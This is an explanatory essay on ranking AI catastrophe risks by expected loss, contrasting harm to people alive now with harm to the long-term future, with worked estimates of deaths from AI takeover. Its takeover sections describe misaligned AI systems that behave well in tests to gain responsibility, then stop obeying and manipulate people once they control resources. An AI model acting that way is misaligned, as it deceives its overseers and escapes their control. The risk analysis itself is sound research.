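# Ranking AI risks by harm to people alive today and by harm to the long-term future

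## What a ranking of AI risks is and why the valuation matters

Researchers, AI companies and governments have described several ways in which artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. Someone could use an AI system to make a weapon, AI systems could take power from people, a few people could use AI to take power from everyone else, or AI could help start a war that nobody wanted. A ranking of AI risks orders these possibilities by how bad they are. It rests partly on probabilities and partly on a judgement about whether to count only the losses of the roughly eight billion people alive now, or also those of the people and civilisations that could come after them. A change in that judgement can change the order even if every probability stays the same.

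### Four sources of catastrophe

Researchers divide AI risks into different categories. The usual two were misuse and accidents when Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued for adding a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes people's incentives even when it works as intended and nobody misuses it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses four categories: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, uses three: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reviewed many such lists and found the choice of categories "fairly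 subjective". A ranking mainly needs categories that separate events that do different kinds of damage, and four are enough for that.

*Misuse* is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm. For example, a small group that wants to kill many people but lacks the training could use an AI system's expertise to make and release a contagious pathogen, causing a pandemic. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. It is less clear how much difference AI makes in practice. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 national security professionals for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Of those who answered on this point, 70 percent said that AI already adds meaningfully to the risk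 of bioweapons or will do so within two to three years. But respondents disagreed about how much the ability to design a pathogen matters while producing and spreading one remains hard.

*AI takeover* means that misaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with what their developers intended, gain effectively all power. Suppose a company hands its research and much of its daily business to AI systems that behave well in every test because good behaviour brings them more responsibility. Once they control enough computers, money and human helpers, they stop obeying. Häggström's *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) points out that such systems would not need robots, since they could manipulate people into acting for them. The definition does not require that humans die. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, treats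 it as a serious possibility that humans survive without power, but says the future would still likely be much less good.

In an *AI-enabled seizure of power*, a small group of people uses AI to gain lasting control over a state or the world. Coups have always needed soldiers and officials who cooperate. A president, a general or the head of an AI company with enough loyal AI systems could do without most of them, leaving few people in a position to refuse. This differs from misuse, which Shah and colleagues define as harm that a user causes against the developer's intent, because the developer may be the one seizing power. The damage also differs from that of a pandemic, since a coup can kill no one and still put a lasting regime in power. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, has a loosely related forecast. Assuming rapid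 AI progress, the median expert saw a roughly 25 percent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will turn authoritarian by 2040. Countries can turn authoritarian without AI, and can later become democratic again, so this figure does not estimate the probability of a lasting AI-enabled seizure of power.

*Accident and structural risk* covers harm that nobody intends, whether from a system failure or from pressures such as an arms race. The example here is a war between nuclear powers. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how AI might weaken that confidence by making it easier to track missiles and submarines that used to be safe. In a crisis, even a government with purely defensive aims would feel pressure to strike first. This could happen even if every AI system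 worked as designed and none took part in the fighting. Ordinary accidents can have structural causes too. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors.

The sources of AI risk overlap. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to smuggle out a copy of it, which combines misalignment and misuse. A ranking has to assign each event to one source, or it will include the same deaths twice, and the simplest rule is to assign an event to whatever started it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also separates risks by initiating mechanism, on the grounds that misalignment, harmful use, organisational failure and competition need not share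 causes or safeguards.

### Ranking by expected loss

To put the sources in order, one needs a number for each. The number here is the *expected loss*: the probability of an outcome multiplied by how bad that outcome would be. Where a source could lead to several outcomes, such as a mild pandemic or a severe one, one does the multiplication for each and adds up the results:

expected loss = (probability of outcome 1 × loss in outcome 1) + (probability of outcome 2 × loss in outcome 2) + …

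The ranking is then the list of sources from the largest expected loss to the smallest.

A hypothetical case with two sources of risk shows how much depends on how "loss" is defined. The numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not forecasts. In a world of 8 billion people, an engineered pandemic has a 5 percent chance of happening and would kill a fifth of the population. Civilisation would recover, so the long-term future would lose only 1 percent of its value. An AI takeover has a 1 percent chance of happening and would kill half the population. The survivors and their descendants would never regain control, so the long-term future would lose 80 percent of its value.

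| | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Share of the future's value lost if it happens | Expected share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 5% | 1.6 billion | 80 million | 1% | 0.05% |
| AI takeover | 1% | 4 billion | 40 million | 80% | 0.8% |

By deaths, the pandemic is twice as bad as the takeover. By the value of the future, the takeover is sixteen times as bad as the pandemic. (The 80 million is an average over what might happen, not a predicted toll. In this example either 1.6 billion people die in the pandemic or none do.)

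Whether the ranking flips between the two measures depends on the inputs. If the probability of takeover is 3 percent, expected deaths from takeover rise to 120 million, and takeover comes first on both measures. If instead the pandemic would damage civilisation so badly that the future lost 20 percent of its value, the expected share lost is 1 percent, and the pandemic comes first on both. Two people may therefore agree entirely on ethics but rank the sources differently because they disagree about how well societies recover from disasters.

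In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) observes that longtermists in the effective altruism movement, a community that tries to work out how to do the most good, now seem to pay more attention to AI risks other than extinction. Hutchinson's possible reasons include the apparent promise of alignment research, the speed of AI progress and worries about government in the United States, none of which is a change in what longtermists value. Hutchinson also suspects that some of the shift has sociological causes, and is unsure how far to follow the shift.

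### What each valuation counts

The two measures in the table are simple versions of two valuations. On the *present-generation valuation*, how bad an outcome is depends only on its effects on people alive now. Deaths are the most obvious of these effects, but they also include injury, oppression and the loss of benefits people would otherwise have enjoyed. On the *longtermist valuation*, how bad an outcome is depends on its effect on the value of the whole future, of which people alive now may be a very small part. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, cite an estimate of 100 trillion future lives if humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. That is more than 12,000 for each person now living, and their other scenarios, which involve space settlement or conscious digital beings, have far more.

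People adopt the present-generation valuation for different reasons. Some hold person-affecting views, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, so failing to create happy people is no loss. The contrast with longtermism is sharpest in the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everyone.

Many published figures on AI catastrophe implicitly use the present-generation valuation. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about events in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The Institute for Security and Technology set its threshold at 10 million deaths. A permanent world dictatorship that killed nobody would meet neither definition, yet on the longtermist valuation it could be among the worst things that ever happened. Such an event is usually called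 an *existential catastrophe*, one that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. Chin treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. This works only because Chin defines "catastrophic" to include severe disruption of the political order as well as millions of deaths.

The terms "longtermist" and "present-generation" describe which losses a valuation counts, not when the catastrophe happens. Writers on AI have often sorted its problems into near-term ones, such as bias and misinformation, and long-term ones, such as takeover. Häggström wants to drop that vocabulary because many leading experts think the decisive advances in AI could come this decade, and calling such an event long-term "invites confusion". Among the national security professionals, 33 percent expected AI to operate beyond human control, with no way to regain it, within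 ten years. A takeover ten years from now would be a near-term event under both valuations, and most people alive today would live to suffer it. The longtermist valuation also counts the losses that follow over later centuries.

The later a catastrophe comes, the fewer of today's people will be alive to be harmed by it, so one that began 150 years from now would count for almost nothing on the present-generation valuation unless lifespans had grown a great deal. That valuation is also narrower than a concern for the near future. Greaves and MacAskill set the boundary between the near and far future at about 100 years, so their near future includes a child born in 2040, whom a strict present-generation valuation leaves out.

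### How likely, how bad, and how much anyone can do

Discussions of AI risk tend to conflate three questions: how likely an outcome is, how bad it would be, and how much anyone can do about it. Expected loss combines only the first two.

Likelihood depends on the period and on how AI progresses, so a ranking has to use the same assumptions for every source. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe, as the survey defined it, at 2 percent by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. The corresponding figures by 2030 were 0.08 and 1 percent. Experiments can show that AI systems fail in a particular way, but, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes, this does not by itself establish a probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment.

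Google DeepMind's choice of topics shows how easy it is to confuse these questions. Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They set mistakes aside because they consider severe harm from mistakes much less likely, given ordinary safety engineering. They set structural risks aside largely because an AI developer can do little about them without new norms or institutions. That second reason concerns what one kind of organisation can achieve, so their focus on misuse and misalignment is not a judgement that these are the two worst risks. A government can create institutions, so it might accept every factual claim in their argument and still put structural risks at the top of its agenda.

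The national security survey is hard to interpret for a related reason. Adversarial misuse came first, with 72 percent of respondents placing it among their top three threats. But the question was about threats to US national security, and respondents could have judged those by likelihood, damage or the need for a response. The result is therefore not a ranking by expected loss to the world, whether that loss is valued by harm to people alive today or by harm to the long-term future.

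Even a correct ranking by expected loss would not settle what to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably does what people want will also do it for people who want to cause harm. If they are right, work on the top risk in a ranking can make the next one worse. Some estimates of how bad an outcome would be may also have little bearing on action. Redwood Research's notes suggest that whether a takeover would kill 25 percent of people or 90 percent probably shouldn't change anyone's plans much. In the two-source case above, expected deaths from takeover would be 20 million at the lower figure and 72 million at the higher, both below the expected deaths from the pandemic.

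### Who needs a ranking, and how to make one

Governments need a ranking of AI risks to act in proportion to each risk's severity and likelihood, which is the purpose Bengio and colleagues give for their report. AI developers have to divide safety work between, say, stopping malicious users and making systems trustworthy. Greaves and MacAskill apply their argument to a society deciding how to spend its money and to individuals deciding how to spend theirs or which career to choose. Their thesis is about the value of the options open to these decision-makers, so it already accounts for what they can do. Decision-makers need not all use the same valuation. A health ministry with a duty to its living citizens and a foundation set up to benefit future generations could agree on the probabilities and still reasonably fund different work.

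Whoever makes the ranking has roughly the same steps to go through:

1. Describe what each source would do to people, institutions and the future, before judging how bad that is.
2. Decide whose interests count.
3. For people alive now, estimate the deaths, and then the *lost benefits*: the longer and better lives they would have had if advanced AI had gone well.
4. For the whole future, estimate the loss from extinction, and separately the loss from *lock-in*, in which values, institutions or a distribution of power become fixed for a very long time while humans survive.
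5. Combine the valuations, if one is unsure which of them is right.
6. Ask what anyone can do about each source, and at what cost.
7. Vary the probabilities and the ethical assumptions in turn, to find out which of them the order depends on.

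## Describing what each source would do before judging how bad it is

The first step in making a ranking is to describe what each source of risk would do, in terms that people with different values could mostly accept. An *outcome profile* does this with four numbers:

1. the probability that the event happens within a stated period
2. the share of living people it would kill
3. the chance that it would cause human extinction
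4. the share of the future's long-run value that it would destroy

The last three are conditional, meaning they describe what follows if the event happens, however unlikely it is. Readers can easily lose track of this. One reader of Redwood Research's notes on deaths from AI takeover had to reread them to check whether the figures assumed that a takeover had happened.

The fourth number is less neutral than the others because nobody can estimate it without some view of what makes a future valuable. It still belongs in a profile because a source that kills few people may do nearly all of its damage to the long-term future.

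### Why one word is not enough

People who work on AI often give estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some of them mean only human extinction, while others also include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two researchers could therefore both give 20 percent even though one expects that everyone would die and the other expects that everyone would live on under the rule of AI systems.

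"Catastrophe" is also unclear without a threshold. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked one panel about two thresholds. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity by 2050, the median was 1 percent if AI progresses slowly and 5 percent if it progresses rapidly. A cyberattack that killed nobody could meet the lower threshold by doing $100 billion of damage, whereas the higher one requires about 800 million deaths. The claim that "experts expect an AI catastrophe by 2050" is therefore true only for the lower threshold.

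A profile lists deaths and extinction separately because even a precise figure for expected deaths doesn't show how likely extinction is. A takeover that is certain to kill half of humanity has the same expected deaths as one with even odds of killing everyone or no one, but the chance of extinction is zero in the first case and 50 percent in the second.

### How many people an AI takeover would kill

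In the 2025 Redwood Research notes, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill around 50 percent of living people in expectation and have around a 25 percent chance of causing extinction. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative. The notes are useful mainly because they break the guess into parts, so readers can see which parts they disagree with.

The definitions are broader than readers might expect. "Death" includes changing people without their consent in a way they would consider as bad as dying, and copying someone's mind into a computer if that person would object even after thinking it over. "Extinction" means that every human is dead within 300 years because of the takeover, so an extinction 200 years from now would count, although it would probably kill nobody alive today.

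Greenblatt starts with industrial expansion. AI systems with effectively all power might build factories, power plants and computers so fast that Earth became uninhabitable, for instance because their waste heat boiled the oceans. If they had no reason to keep humans alive, everyone would die as a by-product. But Greenblatt thinks that moving people into shelters would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and that the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even a very weak motive to spare people might therefore be enough for the AIs to keep them alive.

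The AIs could have such a motive because they care a little about humans, or because someone else would reward them for keeping humans alive. The reward might come from aliens the AIs meet later, or from distant parties they never communicate with but whose behaviour they can predict well enough to strike a kind of bargain (philosophers call this *acausal trade*). Greenblatt puts the chance of at least a small motive at perhaps 85 percent.

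A small motive could still fail. The AIs might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered a great deal to them, or they might be racing one another. They might also never get round to it, as people often neglect cheap things that they care about only slightly. Greenblatt gives these failures about 20 percent:

chance that a small motive exists and is enough ≈ 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

The risk is slightly lower than this because there is perhaps a 30 percent chance that the AIs have a much stronger motive to spare people, which would override most of the failures, and because some AIs might not want to expand fast at all. That leaves about a 25 percent chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 percent chance of extinction. Expected deaths from expansion are about 30 percent of people. Extinction accounts for 15 percentage points of this, and the rest is split equally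 between cases where most people die and cases where fewer do.

AIs might also actively want to kill people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing them. People feature heavily in AI training data, so a misaligned system could end up with strong and strange preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on less specific ones, and estimates an 8 percent chance of many deaths and a 4 percent chance of extinction.

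The last part is the takeover itself, in which killing people might help AIs win or keep power. Failed attempts along the way could also kill many people. Weaker AIs would have more reason to kill, because they would be less sure of winning otherwise. But AIs might need human allies for a while, and Greenblatt points out that human coups usually kill a small fraction of the population. Assuming expansion does not cause extinction, Greenblatt guesses that the takeover kills 25 percent of people in expectation and has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone.

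| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Greenblatt's other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction die; about 30% expected deaths |
| Motives to kill | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself (if expansion does not cause extinction) | 5% | 25% expected deaths |

To combine the three chances of extinction, one can multiply the chances of escaping it each time: 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 0.78. That leaves a 22 percent chance of extinction, close to Greenblatt's rounded 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of takeovers, Greenblatt has about 35 percent of people dying:

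expected share killed ≈ 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51

The notes don't show how the 35 percent was calculated, but the earlier figures give roughly the same result. Excluding the extinction cases, expansion kills about 16 percent of people and the takeover kills about 21 percent. The chance of surviving both is 0.84 × 0.79, or about 66 percent, so about a third of people die, not counting deaths from motives to kill.

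The result depends mostly on the 85 percent estimate. One reader accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance that the AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. With that figure and the same 20 percent failure rate, a small motive saves people from industrial expansion in at most 12 percent of takeovers, and expected deaths rise to around 90 percent.

### Would AIs bother to keep people alive?

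That reader's position is close to the one Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) summarises the book as claiming that the current path to superintelligent AI will kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that sparing humans would take few of a powerful AI's resources. On the book's website, in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, they put the power that eight billion human bodies need at 800 gigawatts, a trivial amount for anything that can harvest the output of a star. But they argue that even easy things don't happen unless someone wants them to. Hardly anyone feeds the nearest anthill, although the sugar would cost almost nothing. A superintelligence would leave people the power they need only if it preferred that to everything else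 it could do with it.

A reader of the Redwood Research notes made a similar point with fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than filling 1 percent of the pantry with apples. In the same way, an AI that liked humans slightly might still prefer another galaxy's worth of whatever it liked more. Greenblatt replied that this describes a slight *preference*, whereas the estimate concerns a slight *willingness to pay*, which would lead an AI to set aside a billionth of its resources however rich it was. People often behave this way. Few would kill the inhabitants of another planet for a marginal gain, even if they cared little about them. The two sides disagree about whether AI systems would come to have values like this, and neither has strong evidence about systems that do not exist yet.

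Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that it would help if an AI did care slightly about humans. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they suggest that an AI with a fondness for humanity might preserve a version edited to suit its tastes, much as people who love nature might remove the parasites from it. Drastic editing would count as death under Greenblatt's definition too, so this is an argument for a higher number and not just a disagreement about definitions.

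In the discussion that followed, Greenblatt raised the estimated chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity from about 25 percent to perhaps 35 percent, and the estimated chance of something "effectively like extinction" to perhaps 25 percent. If the second estimate covers industrial expansion alone and the other parts stay the same, the overall chance of extinction is a little under a third.

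William MacAskill, the philosopher who wrote the case for strong longtermism with Greaves, is more hopeful that humans would survive being disempowered by AI. He thinks it more likely than not, and perhaps 80 percent likely or more, that they would still exist after 2100. He argues that keeping today's whole civilisation going would take only about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so it would be enough if a tiny fraction of AIs cared a tiny amount about doing so. They might care out of nostalgia, because they wanted to study humans, or because they had made promises to the people who helped them.

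The 80 percent figure for survival is only slightly above the 75 percent in the original notes, so this is closer to Greenblatt's view than it sounds. The figure is also a poor guide to deaths. If AIs kept ten thousand people in a reserve and everyone else died, the species would survive, but the second entry in the profile would still be almost 100 percent.

John Clark Levin, in a reply to Greenblatt, expects either relatively few people to die or nearly everyone. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, the great majority of which kill nobody, while about half of the rest kill everyone on board. The more direct argument is that humans who saw the oceans heating up would resist desperately, and the AIs would then either lose or exterminate them. Hospitals, power grids and armies also hold deaths down until they fail, after which deaths can climb very quickly. The argument about resistance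 counts against the cases in which expansion kills most people and the AIs then leave the survivors in peace. It is weaker if AIs gain power gradually, with human help, so that people have little means of resisting by the time they want to.

Levin assigns a 29 percent probability to extinction or a remnant living in zoo-like conditions, 8 percent to a superintelligence killing between 1 and 99 percent of people, and 63 percent to it killing fewer than 1 percent. If AI takes over, Levin's expected death toll is about 89 percent of people, compared with Greenblatt's 50 percent.

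But part of that gap may come from what counts as a takeover. The 89 percent fits the other numbers if the takeovers are exactly the 37 percent of cases in which more than 1 percent of people die, and if the middle group loses half its people on average: (29 + 4) ÷ 37 ≈ 0.89. On this reading, a takeover that killed hardly anyone is counted in the 63 percent and left out of the calculation. If 10 of those 63 points were nearly bloodless takeovers, expected deaths given takeover would fall to about 33 ÷ 47, or 70 percent, even though AI killed as many people as before. AI takeover as defined here includes the bloodless kind, so a profile that used 89 percent would probably overstate Levin's own view.

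None of this changes the fourth entry very much, since Greenblatt also expects a much worse future even if people survive. Yudkowsky and Soares say that confining humanity to a millionth or a billionth of the universe would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale. The dispute is mainly about what happens to people, so it matters most to someone who cares mainly about the people alive at the time.

### Pandemics, seizures of power and wars

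Forecasts about AI-assisted pandemics usually concern much smaller events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, reports estimates by 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters of the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert gave a baseline risk of 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it in April 2025.

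The experts also thought safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. In a scenario where AI let half of non-experts make a live virus, their median estimate was 1.25 percent a year. It fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

A yearly risk of 1.5 percent adds up to about a 36 percent chance of at least one such epidemic in thirty years. The size of the epidemic matters as much as the period. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a case in which AI raises the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, which it equates to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing the deaths by the added probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per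 epidemic, which is terrible but is less than 0.02 percent of humanity.

There is more disagreement about extinction. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* covers a forecasting tournament held in 2022. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in such tournaments, gave median estimates of 0.8 percent for a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen and 0.01 percent for extinction from one. Biorisk experts gave 3 percent and 1 percent, which are about four times and a hundred times higher. Dividing each group's extinction estimate by its catastrophe estimate is crude, but it suggests that superforecasters thought about one in eighty such catastrophes would end in extinction, while the experts thought one in three would.

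Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, gives reasons for the lower figure in AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Davidson argues that full extinction is hard to achieve with a bioweapon, that few people want it, and that defenders will have AI too. Davidson finds it much easier to imagine a coup with permanent effects, because many people want power and some of them will already control advanced AI. Davidson therefore ranks AI-enabled coups second in importance, below AI takeover and above AI-enabled bioterrorism, but admits to not having thought much about the comparison with bioterrorism.

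Davidson put the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 percent, a number Davidson called "very made up". Another interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, gives a 10 percent estimate over thirty years. Some of the conditions for a coup are likely to hold anyway, such as a very small number of companies controlling the most capable systems. It is less likely that a leader would attempt something so egregious and that the attempt would work. If each has a 40 percent chance, both happen 16 percent of the time. Davidson wondered whether the estimate should be higher, since a head of state and a company offer separate routes. The estimate also leaves out every other country, and Davidson thinks already autocratic states, such as China and Russia, are at greater risk.

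Such a coup might need little violence. In Davidson's scenario, a president with a loyal robot army ignores one legal limit after another and sends drones to clear protesters from the streets, but avoids shooting them because looking legitimate is useful. The coup's effect on the long-run future depends heavily on where it happens. A dictator in a weak country could ruin the lives of everyone there and still have almost no influence over what humanity does in later centuries.

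In the Redwood Research discussion, Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear exchange would kill fewer than a billion people directly and probably less than 25 percent of humanity in all. Another participant had heard from a well-informed source that nobody knew whether anyone would survive a nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause, but later decided this information was out of date. Greenblatt made the guess in passing, and it concerns a war fought while AI is advancing very quickly. Such rapid progress could make the famine after the war better or worse.

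### The running example

The profiles below are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow, not forecasts. They replace the earlier two-source case.

| Source | Probability | Living people killed if it happens | Chance of extinction if it happens | Long-run value lost if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse: AI-assisted pandemic | 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| AI takeover | 1% | 50% | 25% | 90% |
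| AI-enabled seizure of power | 2% | 1% | 0% | 30% |
| Accident and structural risk: AI-triggered war | 1% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

All four probabilities cover the same period, and the other columns are averages over every way the event could go. In the takeover row, for example, the 50 percent killed includes the quarter of cases in which everyone dies, so an average of a third of people die in the remaining cases.

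In the pandemic and war rows, the 0.1 percent loss of long-run value comes entirely from extinction. This assumes that civilisation recovers fully whenever anyone survives, which is optimistic. If survivors rebuilt a world that was 2 percent worse for the rest of history, the loss in those rows would be about twenty times as large.

Several inputs are debatable, even as round numbers. Ten percent is high for a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, because it equals the Forecasting Research Institute's median for AI-related catastrophes of *all* kinds above that threshold by 2100, assuming rapid progress. But the 0.1 percent chance that the pandemic causes extinction is low, less than a tenth of what the superforecasters' medians suggest. One percent of humanity is 80 million people, far more than a coup like the one Davidson describes would kill, so that figure allows for deaths from purges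 and civil war. The 1 percent probability of war is not based on any particular forecast.

The 1 percent probability for takeover is far below many specialists' estimates. Davidson's rough figure is 10 percent, and AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a median of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Later calculations use other values in place of the 1 percent to show when the ranking changes.

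## Deciding whose interests count

An outcome profile describes damage to people alive now and to the long-run future, but doesn't specify whose losses matter. A *total view* adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, so on this view a happy life that never begins is a loss, much as a happy life cut short is. Proponents of person-affecting views reject this. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley describes these views as ones on which the importance of a person's welfare depends on the person's "temporal or modal status", meaning when the person exists, or whether the person would also exist if things went differently. Person-affecting views differ on whose welfare matters more, and some give the far future a great deal of weight.

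### The main person-affecting views

The simplest view counts only people alive now. This is the present-generation valuation in its strict form.

A slightly broader view counts everyone who will exist whatever we do. Philosophers call these people *necessary* and those whose existence depends on our choice *contingent*. If a government is choosing between two AI policies, a child due next month is necessary, but a child whose parents would meet under only one of the policies is contingent and does not count on this view.

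The *asymmetric* view treats good and bad lives differently. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) states it for choices that affect only the people we might create. We ought not to create them if their lives would certainly be bad, and we may but don't have to create them if their lives would certainly be good. In a talk on the paper, Thomas gives the usual motivation, which is that someone we create to live a miserable life has a complaint against us, but if we decline to create a happy person, nobody exists to complain.

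Asymmetric views come in two versions, which differ on choices between creating one person and creating another. Suppose we can create either Amy, whose life would be barely worth living, or Bobby, whose life would be wonderful. In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley calls a view *narrow* if it permits us to create Amy and *wide* if it requires us to create Bobby.

| Which of these count? | Deaths of people alive now | Happy people who never exist because of extinction | Future people with good lives, where others would have had better ones | Future people with miserable lives |
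|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | Yes | No | No | No |
| Only people who will exist whatever we do | Yes | No | Almost never | Almost never |
| Narrow asymmetric view | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Wide asymmetric view | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Total view | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the running example, the AI-assisted pandemic has 80 million expected deaths and AI takeover has 40 million. If deaths are the only harm, someone who counts only living or necessary people ranks the pandemic above takeover. The asymmetric views include the same deaths, but can add a great deal to the loss from AI takeover and from a seizure of power, because either could leave a large population living badly for a very long time. They add almost nothing to the loss from the pandemic or the war, because the long-run losses from those two in the example come entirely from extinction.

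### How the asymmetric view can favour the far future

The seizure of power has a 2 percent probability and 1.6 million expected deaths. If one extra miserable life in the future is as bad as one death today, the seizure would have to cause more than about 3.9 billion extra miserable lives to rank above the pandemic. With 100 million births a year, a world regime that lasted a thousand years would pass that number if it made 4 percent of its subjects miserable.

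One might object that the other 96 percent have good lives, and that these should make up for the bad ones. Thomas allows good lives to do this only in part. On one version of the asymmetric view that Thomas works out, the strength of the case for option X over option Y is:

(difference in the welfare of people who exist either way + difference in the welfare of extra people with bad lives), *offset by* the difference in the welfare of extra people with good lives

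Good lives can "offset" bad ones in the sense that they can cancel them but never outweigh them. Suppose X creates two people with lives worth 10 each and one with a life worth −1, and Y creates nobody. The good lives cancel the bad one, the result is zero, and either option is permissible. Now suppose X creates one person at 5 and another at −1, while Y creates a different person at 5. The good lives are equal on both sides, so nothing cancels the bad life and we ought to choose Y. A lasting tyranny is like the second case because at least as many happy people would have existed without it, so its contented subjects do not make up for the miserable ones.

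Thomas then compares three policies. The status quo very probably leads to a great future with 10²⁰ good lives, but carries equally small risks of extinction and of a "drab" future, in which the same number of people have lives that are, on average, barely worth living. The second policy removes the risk of extinction and the third removes the risk of the drab future, each at some loss to people alive now. Thomas assumes that the bad lives in the drab future outweigh that loss, and applies four versions of the asymmetric view. All four rule out the status quo, and none requires removing the risk of extinction. Two require removing the risk of the drab future, and the other two permit either change.

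Someone with an asymmetric view could rank AI-enabled tyranny near the top and care about extinction mainly because it kills people who are already alive. This conclusion depends on how many bad lives there would be. Thomas also mentions, but tentatively rejects, a version of the view that would require keeping the status quo. AI takeover complicates the contrast between tyranny and extinction, because AI systems might kill everyone and then build a large civilisation of their own. If those systems could suffer, the asymmetric view would count their suffering.

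### The non-identity problem

It is hard to say whether a future is worse for the people in it, because our acts change who is born. *How to neglect the long term* (Wilkinson, 2023) uses Derek Parfit's example of a community that must choose between depleting its resources and conserving them. Depletion makes life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many centuries. The choice also affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. Even a small change in the timing of conception produces a different child, because a different sperm and egg come together. After a few centuries, almost nobody alive in the depleted world would have existed if the community had conserved its resources. If their lives are still worth living, depletion has not made them worse off.

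The same reasoning applies to a seizure of power. Suppose a junta takes over the world in 2040, and its subjects in 2300 are poorer and less free than the people who would have lived under democracy, but are still glad to be alive. None of them would have existed without the junta, so it has made the world of 2300 a worse place to live without making anyone in it worse off.

Because of the non-identity problem, views on which a harm must have a victim tend towards counting only people who already exist. A large enough event soon changes who will be born, so the category of necessary people, meaning those who will exist whichever outcome occurs, in practice contains only people alive now and those conceived before the effects spread. On a narrow asymmetric view, people conceived later count only if their lives are bad.

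Wide views avoid this by comparing people who fill similar places in two outcomes. Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* develops one such view, which pairs as many people as possible in one outcome with "counterparts" in the other. A subject of the junta could then count as worse off than a citizen of the democracy that never came about. Thomas thinks people's identities may still matter, and cites an example from the philosopher David Boonin. It doesn't seem wrong to breed a horse that will have a good life for a horse instead of having a child whose life would contain more welfare, but it would seem wrong to give the same individual the worse of two lives.

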